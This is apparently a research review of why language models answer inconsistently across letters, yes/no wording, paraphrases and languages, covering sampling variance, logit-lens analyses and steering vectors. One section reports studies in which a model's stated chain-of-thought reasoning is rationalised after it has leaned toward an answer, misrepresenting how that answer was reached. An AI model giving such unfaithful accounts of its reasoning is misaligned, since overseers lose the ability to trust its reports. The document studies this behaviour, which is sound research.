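Patching supports part of this account. At the end of each option, the models carry a signal of whether that option is correct. Wong and colleagues in effect swapped this signal between the right option and a wrong one, leaving the rest of each vector unchanged. The score of the wrong option's letter then rose toward the score that letter gets when it labels the right answer, covering 87 percent of the gap in Llama and 45 percent in Qwen. But patching the information about which option wins overall had almost no effect at the end of the options. It changed the output only at the last token before the letter, so the choice that a probe can read early may not be in the form that the model uses.

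The two studies found a late step at which an answer could be lost, but neither showed a model losing an answer it had. Wiegreffe and colleagues analysed correct answers, and the probes in the other study predicted the model's choice, whether or not it was right.

### Preferences for letters and for yes or no

A preference for one letter could do the damage at that step. Suppose that B is right and that a model's assessment of the options gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

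| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the options | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference for the letter | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The model answers A, although it rated B highest. If the right option were listed first, its total would be 3.5 and the model would get the question right. If the right option had led by 2 points instead of 1, the preference would have made no difference. A preference can change an answer only if the answer's lead is smaller than the preference. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that leads were often small on harder benchmarks, even when the answer was right.

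Such preferences are common but differ between models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes models that favour option A or the last option. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), which moved the right answer to each of the four places in turn, found that some models avoid D. Because D was always the last option, the test could not show whether those models avoid the letter or the position. Their average scores hardly changed, since the right answers in the original test were spread fairly evenly over the letters.

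*SCOPE* (2025) measures a model's preference for certain option positions by using prompts with no meaningful content, so that only the preference can determine the answer. Researchers can also cancel the preference by asking the same question with the options in every order and taking the most common choice. If a model gives the right answer under this procedure but not in the original order, the fact was available to it and the format caused the error.

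Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate preference for "no" in every model it tested on yes-or-no benchmarks, usually with less bias in larger models. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), replacing neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent in English, depending on the model. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no", including current reasoning models.

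An answer of "no" combines a verdict on the statement, a choice of word, and often a choice between the first and second printed options. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied these independently in 1.35 million trials with ten leading models. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word or the position, not from the verdict. The questions were moral dilemmas, for which a model has no stored answer, but a preference for a word should also affect answers to factual questions.

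A preference for "yes" or "no" could give a model different scores on a yes-or-no test in two languages, even if it has the same knowledge in both. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) asked models for judgements about stories and found a preference for "no" in every model and language when the question was plainly worded. The preference had an average size of 0.11, equivalent to a judgement receiving 39 percent of the answers when "yes" expressed it and 61 percent when "no" did. More than half of the variation in size depended on the particular combination of model and language.

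### Opposite questions with the same answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested whether models contradict themselves on yes-or-no comparisons. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one question in each pair has the answer "yes". They told the models to reason before answering.

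One pair of questions compares the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered "no" in 126 of 200, although the right answer is "yes". A consistent model that answered "no" to the first question 198 times would answer "no" to the second only about twice, so random sampling cannot explain the contradiction.

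An output bias alone would make the model write the wrong word after working out the right comparison. Arcuschin and colleagues found cases where the reasoning stayed the same and the model failed to reverse its answer, but they were less common. In the example, the reasoning changed. Gemini compared hemispheres for the question about the river, but for the question about the salt flat, its reasoning was that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. It put both places in the right countries each time, so it had the facts it needed. The fault was in its reasoning, which applied a different standard to those facts in each answer.

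A preference for "no" may still have caused the fault. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that models often lean towards an answer first and then produce reasoning to fit it. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity before it began to reason, to predict how often it would say "yes" to each type of question. The best probe explained about two-thirds of the variation between types. That figure is probably too high, because it is the best result from many combinations of layer and token position. The researchers also did not alter the activity to see whether the answers would change too. The leaning varied with the type of comparison, such as "released later than", so the model does not simply favour one word.

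Retrieval failure is a serious rival explanation. Across the eight models with at least 30 contradictory pairs, a median of 52 percent of those pairs differed in their facts but not in their argument. A model might give a film different release dates in the two answers, for example. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models select facts to suit the answer, but they accept that the wording could instead affect which facts a model recalls. Only the pairs in which the argument changed and the facts did not, a median of 18 percent, rule out that possibility.

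Forcing the models to choose an answer also contributed to the contradictions. When they were allowed to answer "N/A", Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of contradictory pairs fell from 2.2 to 1.0 percent, which fits its response that the question about the salt flat had no meaningful answer. GPT-4o-mini's rate, the highest of all the models, barely moved, from 13.5 to 12.8 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short allowance for thinking had the lowest rate, at 0.04 percent. A pair counted as contradictory only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed its general leaning on that type of question.

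### How much inconsistency chance produces

Because of random sampling, a model can contradict itself even when nobody changes the question. Suppose that it answers a question correctly with probability *p* each time, independently of its other answers. Two answers differ in correctness if one is right and the other wrong, which can happen in either order:

chance of disagreement = *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

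For *p* = 0.8, this is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, or 32 percent.

| Chance of a right answer | Chance that two answers disagree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |

A study that sampled one answer to each of two paraphrases could find 32 percent disagreement even if the paraphrases had no effect. This would happen if the model had an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly. A model that always got four-fifths of the questions right and always got the rest wrong would have the same overall accuracy but no disagreement. Researchers therefore cannot work out this baseline disagreement from accuracy and have to measure it by repeating the same wording and counting how often the answers differ.

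It is not enough to repeat only the original wording. Let *p* be the chance of a right answer with the original and *q* the chance with the paraphrase. One answer to each will disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8, that comes to 50 percent, exactly the same as the disagreement between two answers to the original. The paraphrase would appear to do nothing, although it raised accuracy by 30 points. The right baseline is the average disagreement within the two wordings, here (50 + 32) ÷ 2 = 41 percent. The excess over this baseline is always

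(*p* − *q*)²,

which in this case is 0.3² = 0.09, the remaining 9 points. It is zero only when the paraphrase has no effect on accuracy.

Arcuschin and colleagues came close to this design by sampling each question ten times. GPT-4o-mini's rate of contradictory pairs stayed between 12.7 and 13.7 percent when they changed the amount of randomness. For the eight models with the lowest rates, they collected 100 answers to each question in the contradictory pairs, and about 76 percent of the pairs still counted as contradictory. Many of the others had probably met the threshold partly by chance.

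#### Always choosing the most probable token

Faghih and colleagues ruled out random sampling by having each model always produce its most probable next token. A very small shift in probability can still change the answer. If a model gives "Ottawa" a probability of 51 percent and "Toronto" 49 percent, it will always answer "Ottawa". A paraphrase that moves two percentage points from "Ottawa" to "Toronto" will make it always answer "Toronto", although the model's internal state has hardly changed.

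The most probable first token also may not begin the most probable answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Canada starts its reply with "Toronto" 35 percent of the time, with "Ottawa" 30 percent of the time, and with "The" 25 percent of the time, which leads to "The capital is Ottawa". It would answer Ottawa 55 percent of the time under random sampling, but never if it always chose the most probable first token.

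Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, found a similar effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it when Kreeda Bharti was established. The question was based on a Hindi source, and the correct answer is 1992. With the usual randomness, the model's answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of about eight years. With randomness turned off, it gave the same wrong answer, 1986, every time. The researchers note that even then, the probabilities can vary slightly between runs of the same prompt because of rounding in the hardware and differences in how some models route their computation.

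### Variance and the gap between languages

Piratla and colleagues argue that this kind of scatter causes most of the gap between languages. They distinguish two kinds of error in a second language. In a biased error, the model's most probable answer differs from the one in the source language, where the fact was mainly documented. In an unbiased error, the most probable answer is the same in both languages, but the model is less confident of it in the second, so random sampling picks other answers more often.

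They represent this with the scores that a model gives to possible answers. In the unbiased case, the scores in the second language are those of the source language multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, which flattens the probabilities. With invented scores of 3, 1 and 0 for three cities, halved in the second language, the probabilities are:

| Answer | Source language | Second language, unbiased |
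|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 84% | 63% |
| Toronto | 11% | 23% |
| Montreal | 4% | 14% |

Accuracy falls by 21 points, although the model ranks the cities in the same order. If the program sampled many answers in each language and took the most common one, both languages would give "Ottawa" and the gap would vanish. If the error were biased, so that "Toronto" led in the second language, the same procedure would give different answers in the two languages every time. Taking the most common answer can therefore distinguish the two kinds of error.

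The account also predicts that high confidence in the source language will carry over. If *c* is the probability of the leading answer in the source language, *m* the number of possible answers and *γ* the factor that shrinks the scores, its probability in the second language is at least

1 ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)^(1 − *γ*) × ((1 − *c*) ÷ *c*)^*γ*].

If there are three possible answers and the scores are halved in the second language, an answer with 84 percent confidence in the first language will have at least 62 percent in the second, and one with 99 percent will have at least 88 percent.

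#### Ten answers to each question

Piratla and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ECLeKTic and on a version of MMLU that mixes languages within a question. They sampled ten answers to each question. For ECLeKTic's free-form answers, they converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, averaged the vectors separately for the source language and for the other languages, and measured the distance between the two averages. The distance shrank steadily as they averaged more answers. For roughly 90 percent of the questions, the distance with ten answers was about as small as the distance between correct answers. On the mixed-language MMLU, where they could compare the chosen options directly, they estimated that 95 percent of the questions were unbiased.

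The shrinking distance is weaker evidence than it looks. For two languages with *n* samples each, the expected squared distance between the averages is

squared distance between the true averages + (variance in language 1 + variance in language 2) ÷ *n*.

The last term shrinks as *n* grows, whether or not there is any bias. The argument therefore depends on the distance that remains, and so on the 90 percent figure. But the researchers pooled all the other languages, so a bias confined to one, such as Japanese, could go unnoticed among ten others. An average can also be right when every answer is wrong, for example if the correct year is 1992 and a model says 1982 half the time and 2002 the other half.

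The 90 percent figure is a share of all questions, including those that a model answers correctly in every language, so it does not mean that variance causes 90 percent of the gap. For example, a model might get 70 of 100 questions right in the source language and 55 in another. If ten of the 100 are biased, they could account for ten of the 15 lost answers.

Better evidence comes from the ECLeKTic questions that ask for a year, because the researchers could compare the most common answers exactly. The more confident a model was in the source language, the more often its most common answers agreed across languages, and at high confidence the gap was close to zero.

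They also tried reducing the scatter within a single answer by adding translations of the question to the prompt, none of them in the script of the source language. With five translations, the share of questions answered correctly in both languages rose for every model:

| Model | Question alone | With five translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2% | 45.3% |
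| GPT-5 mini | 29.0% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7% | 35.7% |

But besides averaging out noise, translations give the model other names for the subject and other words for the relation, which might help it retrieve a fact it did not retrieve when asked the original question.

### What high variance may be a sign of

Someone who thinks the problem lies in storage or retrieval can accept all these results and still ask what causes the variance. A model that has barely learned a fact, or retrieves it weakly, will also spread its probability over several answers. The flattened probabilities in the second language would look the same whether the model recalled "Ottawa" strongly and lost confidence while producing the answer, or recalled it weakly from the start. Piratla and colleagues themselves say the cause of the variance is unclear.

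The same reply applies to preferences for letters and for yes or no, since these overturn only answers with a small lead, which may be a sign of weak knowledge. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models' stated reasoning was more likely to misrepresent how they reached an answer when their initial belief was weak.

One of Piratla and colleagues' own experiments suggests that the problem lies in retrieval. They took questions in the second language and replaced the names of people, places and organisations with their forms in the source language. This recovered 60 to 70 percent of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models had lost. The models still had to answer in the second language, so difficulty in producing the answer cannot explain that part of the loss, unless a borrowed name gave the answer away. More likely, the models had trouble recognising the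 subject. Yet they can answer a question about a name without having seen it in that question's script. The name Pavagadh appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, but the models answered a question about it correctly in almost every language.

It also remains possible that models store knowledge separately for each language. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained models on pairs of languages and found cases where learning a fact in one language barely helped in the other. It interprets these cases as knowledge held in substantially or completely separate compartments. At least some of the models had only 360 million parameters, so they may share less between languages than GPT-5 does.

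Repeated sampling can settle part of the dispute. If the most common of many answers is right, random sampling caused the individual errors, but if the right answer appears and is outvoted, sampling alone does not explain the error. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) found errors of the second kind in mathematics and corrected some of them, mostly in Japanese, by using the model's answers in other languages. Voting barely helped with the English factual questions that Yang and colleagues used, so chance may explain more of the gap between languages than of the errors within one language.

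A successful vote doesn't explain why the model was uncertain. Researchers could investigate this by varying the language of the question and the language of the answer independently. If the inconsistency depends mainly on the answer's language, the model is losing confidence as it produces the answer. If it depends on the question's language, and especially on the names in it, retrieval is the more likely cause. Researchers could also test the effect of further training. If training a model on the fact more often in the source language makes its answers in the second language more consistent, weak storage was at least part of the problem. If training on unrelated facts has the same effect, the model had already stored enough to answer.

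The most direct evidence would come from the middle layers. If the answer is lost in the output, it should be as strong in those layers for a question in the second language as for one in the source language, and weaken only later. If storage or retrieval is weak, the answer should be weaker in the second language as soon as it appears. Copying the source-language vector into the second-language run, one layer at a time, would show how late in the computation the answer can still be recovered.

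## At which layer the right answer disappears

Several teams have asked models questions in different languages and used the logit lens to see where the right answer ranks among all the words in the vocabulary at each layer. If the right answer reaches first place in the middle layers and then falls behind a wrong one, the output stage failed. If it never comes close to first place, the model either has not stored the fact or has not retrieved it. The lens cannot distinguish these two cases, so researchers also change the question, or the model's internal activity, to see whether the right answer then appears.

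Two of these studies seem to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues trace inconsistent answers to the last few layers, but Lu and colleagues found no right answer midway through the computation for nearly four-fifths of the errors they studied.

### The switch to the language of the question

Wang and colleagues built KLAR, a dataset of 2,619 facts in 17 languages, covering 20 relations, from capitals to musical instruments. Each prompt is a question followed by "The answer is:", so the model has to recall the answer at the prompt's last token. They left out relations with several right answers, such as which country borders another. They also checked the whole answer, because checking only its first token can miss errors. In Chinese, "South America" and "Antarctica" start with the same token, and one of the models they tested answered "South America" when the right answer was "Antarctica".

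They tested LLaMA2-7B in 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M, a much smaller model, in seven. English makes up 89.7 percent of LLaMA2's training text but 31.3 percent of BLOOM's.

To find out what the vector at the last token represents at each layer, researchers compared prompts in different languages. Some pairs asked for the same fact, such as the capital of Canada in English and in Chinese. Others shared only the relation, such as the capital of Canada and the capital of Spain, or shared nothing, such as the capital of Canada and the official language of Spain. Around layer 9, the vectors for unrelated questions became less similar, so the vectors had begun to reflect the relation. A few layers later, the vectors for Canada's capital and Spain's capital also separated, which suggests that they represented the particular answer. The vectors for the same fact stayed similar until near the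 end, when they became specific to each language.

| Stage | LLaMA2-7B (32 layers) | BLOOM-560M (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the relation | From about layer 9 | From about layer 9 |
| Extracting the answer | Layers 12 to 28 | Layers 15 to 19 |
| Switching to the question's language | From layer 28 | From layer 19 |

In LLaMA2, most of the words the lens showed in the middle and upper layers were English, whatever the language of the question. In BLOOM, they were a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages written in the Latin alphabet. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models represent facts in a form that is largely independent of the question's language and need not be English.

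They then examined facts that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. On average, the right answer rose through the middle layers much as it does when the model answers correctly, but a wrong answer overtook it as the model switched to the other language. In some examples from LLaMA2, the right answer ranked first in English before the model lost it, as with the capitals of West Germany in Chinese, the Netherlands in Spanish and Texas in Korean.

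Wang and colleagues do not report what share of the errors follows this pattern. An average rank can improve greatly even if the right answer reaches first place in only a minority of cases.

A failed switch also doesn't fully explain an answer like "Toronto". A model that simply couldn't translate "Ottawa" might leave the word in English or misspell it in Chinese. Toronto is a different city, so some part of the network must have made it more likely. The last layers may contain separate associations for Chinese, in which case the error is partly due to separate storage. Or "Toronto" may have been a strong candidate throughout, and became the top answer when "Ottawa" became less likely. The ranks alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

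### Skipping the last layers

If the last layers lose right answers, skipping them should help. Wang and colleagues replaced them with a linear function:

final vector ≈ *W* × vector at layer *n* + *b*,

where *W* is a matrix and *b* a vector. They estimated one function for each language from questions that the model answered correctly, using 25 for each relation. The function therefore captures how the vector usually changes between layer *n* and the output when all goes well. In LLaMA2 it starts at layer 30, and in BLOOM at layer 21.

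This shortcut raised LLaMA2's average accuracy from 71.5 to 76.1 percent and BLOOM's from 43.2 to 51.7 percent. The overlap in correct answers between languages also rose, from 70.4 to 75.5 percent in LLaMA2 and from 54.2 to 60.3 percent in BLOOM. However, the shortcut also improved answers to English questions, which need no switch of language.

| Model | Language of the question | Original accuracy | With shortcut | Gain in points |
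|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | English | 81.4% | 85.1% | 3.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Other languages (calculated average) | 70.6% | 75.3% | 4.7 |
| BLOOM-560M | English | 46.8% | 58.2% | 11.4 |
| BLOOM-560M | Other languages (calculated average) | 42.6% | 50.6% | 7.9 |

LLaMA2 gained only one point more in the other languages than in English, and BLOOM gained more in English. So the last layers lose some right answers, but much of the shortcut's improvement is unrelated to changing language.

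The shortcut also left most errors in place, reducing the total by about 16 percent in LLaMA2 and 15 percent in BLOOM. A linear function is a crude substitute for several layers, so some of the remaining errors may still arise in those layers. But Wang and colleagues tuned the shortcut for each language to maximise accuracy and evaluated it on all of KLAR, including the questions they had used to fit it, so the gains may be slightly too high.

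### Errors with and without the right answer midway

Lu and colleagues counted how often the right answer appears before an error. They wrote prompts for 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, for a total of 2,862 items. The facts cover ten relations, including currencies, religions and the colours of objects. They checked whether the right answer in English was the top word at layer 21 of the 28 layers in Llama-3.2-3B.

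Outside English, the model answered only 21.3 percent of the prompts correctly. Of the wrong answers, 21.7 percent had the right English word in first place at layer 21 and 78.3 percent did not. Lu and colleagues illustrate this split with curves for Japanese, but the percentages cover all 2,385 prompts in the five languages other than English. For every 1,000 prompts, the results are:

| | Right English word leads at layer 21 | It does not lead | Total |
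|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 161 | 52 | 213 |
| Final answer wrong | 171 | 616 | 787 |
| Total | 332 | 668 | 1,000 |

The figure of about one in five depends on the choice of layer, although it is fairly stable across the layers just before the end. At layer 20, the right English word led in only 12 percent of the wrong answers. The share was between 23 and 25 percent from layers 22 to 25, then jumped to 51 percent at layer 26. That jump may come partly from the marking, because Lu and colleagues counted a token as correct if it appeared anywhere in the right answer, so a fragment of a word could pass.

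### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and colleagues selected facts that their models knew in English, whereas Lu and colleagues counted every error. A model that never learned which university a novelist attended will get the question wrong in every language, and the right answer will not appear in its middle layers. Such errors add to the 616.

The English results make it possible to estimate how much this matters. On the test questions, Llama-3.2-3B was right 61.3 percent of the time in English. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, then out of 1,000 prompts in other languages, 613 concern facts that the model gets right in English. It answers at most 213 of these correctly, so at least

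613 − 213 = 400

of its errors concern facts it gets right in English. At most 171 of those errors had the right English word in first place at layer 21, or 43 percent. Selecting facts the model knows in English could therefore double the share of errors that look like output effects, but it would not make them a majority.

The studies also measured different things. Wang and colleagues tracked the average rank of the right answer, while Lu and colleagues required it to come first. An answer that climbs from 10,000th place to fifth improves the average but counts as missing in the table above. The studies also used different models and prompts. LLaMA2 answered 53.9 percent of KLAR's questions correctly in Chinese, whereas Llama-3.2-3B answered 2.4 percent of the Chinese test prompts correctly in the other study.

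### What the logit lens gets wrong

The test questions that Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly in English also provide a check on the lens. For about a quarter of them, the right word was not ranked first at layer 21. The proportion was similar in the other languages (52 of 213). If the lens also missed a quarter of the right answers that preceded errors, the 171 would rise to about 230, more than half of the 400. These data therefore can't show which kind of failure is more common for facts that the model knows in English.

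Some right answers also disappear in English, where the model has nothing to translate. When the right word ranked first at layer 21, the model still gave a wrong final answer to 19 percent of the English questions, compared with 51 percent in the other languages. Translation probably explains much of the difference, but not the whole loss. The model could therefore also lose the right answer in its last layers when an English question is reworded, even though the language stays the same.

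The lens reads one token at a time, but many names need several, so a token it finds may begin the right answer or another name that starts the same way. Wang and colleagues tested whether the lens could replace the model's final layers. They took the top tokens from LLaMA2's layer 30, translated them with Google Translate and scored the results. Even in English, this method was right only 43.1 percent of the time, compared with 81.4 percent for the complete model.

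The lens may also rank words too high if they were common in training. It turns every vector into a ranking of the vocabulary, even a vector that contains little specific information, and frequent words may then end up near the top by default. This matters for Lu and colleagues' dataset because many of the answers are common words, such as colours, religions and languages. A right answer like "Christianity" could rank first even if the model had retrieved nothing about the country. Researchers could check this by measuring how often "Christianity" also ranks first for countries where it is the wrong answer.

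The same problem affects claims that models "think in English". A vector that represents the idea of a capital city, in no particular language, still has to appear in the lens as some word, and in a model trained mostly on English that word is likely to be English. The mixture of languages in BLOOM's middle layers fits this explanation, since BLOOM was trained on a greater mixture of languages.

Lu and colleagues add that the lens may be unreliable in the early layers. It is therefore a poor tool for checking whether a model recognised the subject of a question, the step where some failures may begin.

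### Bringing the answer back with steering vectors

Lu and colleagues also changed the model's activity, using one steering vector for each of the two kinds of error.

The translation vector is meant to correct errors in which the right English answer appears but the model doesn't translate it. The vector is the average difference between the model's activity on translation requests and on factual prompts. Among questions where the right English word ranked first at layer 21, adding the vector at that layer raised the share of correct final answers from 39.56 to 67.74 percent.

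These percentages are simple averages over five languages, and Chinese has a large effect on them. The share of right English answers that the model converted into Chinese rose from 0 to 67.2 percent after the change. The average for the other four languages rose from 49 to 68 percent. That is still a substantial improvement, as we would expect if the model can translate these answers but often doesn't.

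The recall vector is meant to correct errors in which the right English answer never appears. Lu and colleagues made it by giving the model prompts with five worked examples and averaging its activity at the last token. They then doubled this average and added it at layer 3 while the model answered prompts without examples. They used the same vector for all ten relations and all the languages, so it could not contain the answer to any particular question. For prompts in languages other than English, it raised the share with the right English word ranked first at layer 21 from 29 to 52 percent.

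The next table gives the accuracy of the final answers on the test questions.

| Language | Original | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

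Lu and colleagues report an average gain of 19.04 points from using both vectors. Their table implies about 21 points for the five languages other than English, perhaps because the 19.04 figure comes from a different division of the data. Most of the gain came from the recall vector, which raised the average from about 20 to 39 percent by itself. Adding the translation vector raised it by only another 2 points.

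Since the recall vector supplies no facts, many of the answers it recovered must have been stored already, which points to retrieval failure. An ablation experiment supports this. For each relation, Lu and colleagues found the five attention heads that contributed most to correct answers in English. Switching these heads off badly damaged correct answers in other languages but had little or no effect when the model was already failing. After they added the recall vector, switching the heads off did damage again. The vector apparently led the model to use a route it normally uses in English.

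But the model may have failed to identify the task rather than failed to retrieve the fact. The recall vector raised accuracy in English by 11 points, even though English questions should already use the English route. The vector comes from prompts with worked examples, which show that the next word should be a short answer. Before Lu and colleagues intervened, the top word in the late layers was often nonsense, such as "WHAT".

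Some of the prompts were also poor tests of recall. The Japanese and Korean versions of "Elephant is biologically classified as a" are complete sentences meaning "Elephants are biologically classified", so "mammal" is not a natural continuation of either. Animal classification makes up about a tenth of the dataset.

*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model, Llama-3.2-3B, did much better on KLAR. With three worked examples in each prompt, it answered 65 percent of the questions correctly across 17 languages. KLAR tests different facts, so the comparison is loose, but a gap this large suggests that many of the 616 errors would disappear with a clearer prompt. Lu and colleagues found that five worked examples outperformed their own vectors.

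### Recognising the subject in another language

Recall can also fail in the layers between the question and the middle of the network. To use what it knows about France, a model has to connect the Japanese name for the country with the information it learned under the English name. Liu and colleagues call this entity alignment. They measured it in 12 models by asking them to translate the subjects and answers in KLAR for all 136 pairs of the 17 languages.

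Language pairs with better alignment also had a larger overlap in correct answers. For the subjects, the correlation was above 0.7 in every model. This is weak evidence of a causal link, because a model with more training in a language will probably be better at both translation and factual questions.

The results for individual facts show that alignment alone is often not enough for a model to answer correctly in both languages. Liu and colleagues counted a fact as aligned if the model could translate either the subject or the answer in at least one direction. By this generous test, Llama-3.2-3B aligned 98 percent of the facts across language pairs, but it answered only 53 percent correctly in both languages. Of the facts it did not answer correctly in both, at most 4 percent were unaligned. In OLMo-2-1B, a small model trained mainly on English, that share could be as high as 46 percent.

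A model that can translate a name on request may still not connect the two names while answering a question. To test this, Liu and colleagues put the subject's English name into the question and left everything else unchanged. In one version, the English name replaced the original, so a Japanese question asked for the capital of "France" in Latin letters. In the other, the English name followed the original in brackets.

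| Model | Original question | English name only | Both names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 75% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 75% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43% | 54% | 56% |

When given both names, Llama 3.2 3B made about a fifth fewer errors and OLMo 2 13B nearly a quarter fewer. The models still had to answer in the original language, so better translation of the answer is unlikely to be the direct cause. The gains were largest for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Piratla and colleagues found a similar result with Gemini models, which recovered most of their lost accuracy when questions contained names in the source language.

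Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to follow the answers in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 13B. When the question included the English name, the right answer ranked higher in the original language and in the six other languages they checked, as we would expect if the name helped the model retrieve the fact. But the difference was clearest in the later layers, so the ranks do not show exactly where the improvement began.

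Most errors remained even with both names. Trouble recognising the subject can therefore explain only some of the errors in the larger multilingual models, unless these models do not always recognise the subject from its English name.

### The layers before and after training

In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding consistent answers during training also changes where in the model the right word appears. They used reinforcement learning on two models with about 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2, which is trained mainly on English, and Qwen2.5, which is multilingual. Each training question was multiple choice and was asked in 12 languages. The model earned 1 point for each language in which it chose the right option, lost half a point for each answer that wasn't among the options, and earned an extra point for getting all 12 right.

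OLMo-2's accuracy on KLAR, whose questions have no answer options, rose from 24.6 to 33.0 percent in seven languages used in the training and from 13.3 to 19.2 percent in ten languages that were not. The researchers had removed overlapping facts from the test, so the model could not have learned the answers during the training.

The logit lens was applied to OLMo-2 before and after training. On a question in Spanish, the original model's layers pointed to "London" but not to the Spanish form, "Londres". After training, "Londres" rose earlier and overtook "London" in the later layers. A Chinese example showed the same change. The original model's failure resembles LLaMA2's failure to switch languages. However, the comparison before and after training rests on example prompts, so it doesn't show how many of the gains came about this way.

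The errors suggest that most did not. The original model's most common failure was incoherent output, including random numbers, the word "what" and mixtures of several languages. Von Rad and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to a reduction in such answers. As with the nonsense words in Llama-3.2-3B, the model may never have settled on giving an answer, so these errors are almost no evidence of whether it had stored the fact.

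Apart from incoherent output, the typical failure depended on the script. When asked in French or Spanish, the model often gave the right answer in English. These errors clearly arise at the output stage, and the person asking might not consider "London" a factual error. Russian questions showed the same pattern despite the different alphabet. In most languages with other scripts, the model more often answered in the right language but named the wrong thing. It could have failed to convert the right answer into that language, as with "Toronto", or failed to retrieve the fact from the question.

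Training fixed some of the answers in the wrong language but created nearly as many new ones. Many of the new errors involved names of people, companies and places. The training questions came from Wikidata, which often gives the English form of these names in every language, so a model rewarded for matching Wikidata's labels would learn to answer in English.

The paper's account of these failures may be unreliable because two parts of it disagree. In the main results, accuracy on KLAR falls only in Greek and Hebrew, but in the analysis of failures, Russian is the only language that got worse. The analysis may come from a different training run.

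Von Rad and colleagues also looked for neurons that were active mainly for one language. After reinforcement learning, those for Arabic and Japanese were more concentrated in the last layers. This fits the idea that the model handles facts in a shared form for longer before switching to the question's language. The researchers did not switch these neurons off, though, so they cannot say whether the change improved the answers.

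### When both answers can be right

Many of the questions in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) have more than one acceptable answer. One example is the nationality of someone with two citizenships. A model may prefer one answer in English and another in German without being wrong in either, so a difference between languages doesn't always mean that the right answer was lost.

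Manev asked Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick the same questions in six languages. He collected 20 answers to each question per language from each model and compared how often each answer occurred. The distance between two languages is 0 when the same answers occur equally often in both and 1 when they have no answers in common. The average distance ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. Answers about occupations differed most, at 0.41, and answers about capitals least, at 0.13. Random sampling must account for some of this distance.

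He then tried to make one model, Gemma 3 12B, answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. He built steering vectors by contrasting the answers it preferred in English with those it preferred in the other language. For comparison, he prompted the model in English to answer from the perspective of someone from the relevant language community.

In the comparison with the clearest results, the steering vector reduced the distance between the English and German answers from 0.52 to 0.44, and the instruction reduced it to 0.40. For Bulgarian, the distance fell from 0.58 to 0.50 with the vector and to 0.49 with the instruction. The differences for Spanish were too small to be statistically reliable.

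The vectors also disturbed answers that needed no correction. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector moved the answers for 182 ordinary subjects further from the Bulgarian pattern and those for only 36 closer to it. The instruction had much milder side effects.

Because an instruction in English was enough, Gemma could evidently reach many of the alternative answers from an English question. Manev concludes that the inconsistency is at least partly a problem of selection, in which the model has several answers available and the language of the question affects which one it gives. The best layer for the steering vector was usually late for German and Spanish, but sometimes earlier for Bulgarian. He found these layers by trying all 48 and keeping the one that worked best. This identifies a good layer for influencing the choice, but the model may normally make the choice at a different one.

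## Whether different active components mean separate copies of a fact

Chen and colleagues found that paraphrases of a question had few knowledge neurons in common. The model may store a separate copy of the fact for each paraphrase, but the neurons would also differ if it stored the fact once and used different components to retrieve it. For example, English and Chinese questions about Canada's capital need different components to recognise the country's name and to write the answer, whether or not they use the same stored fact.

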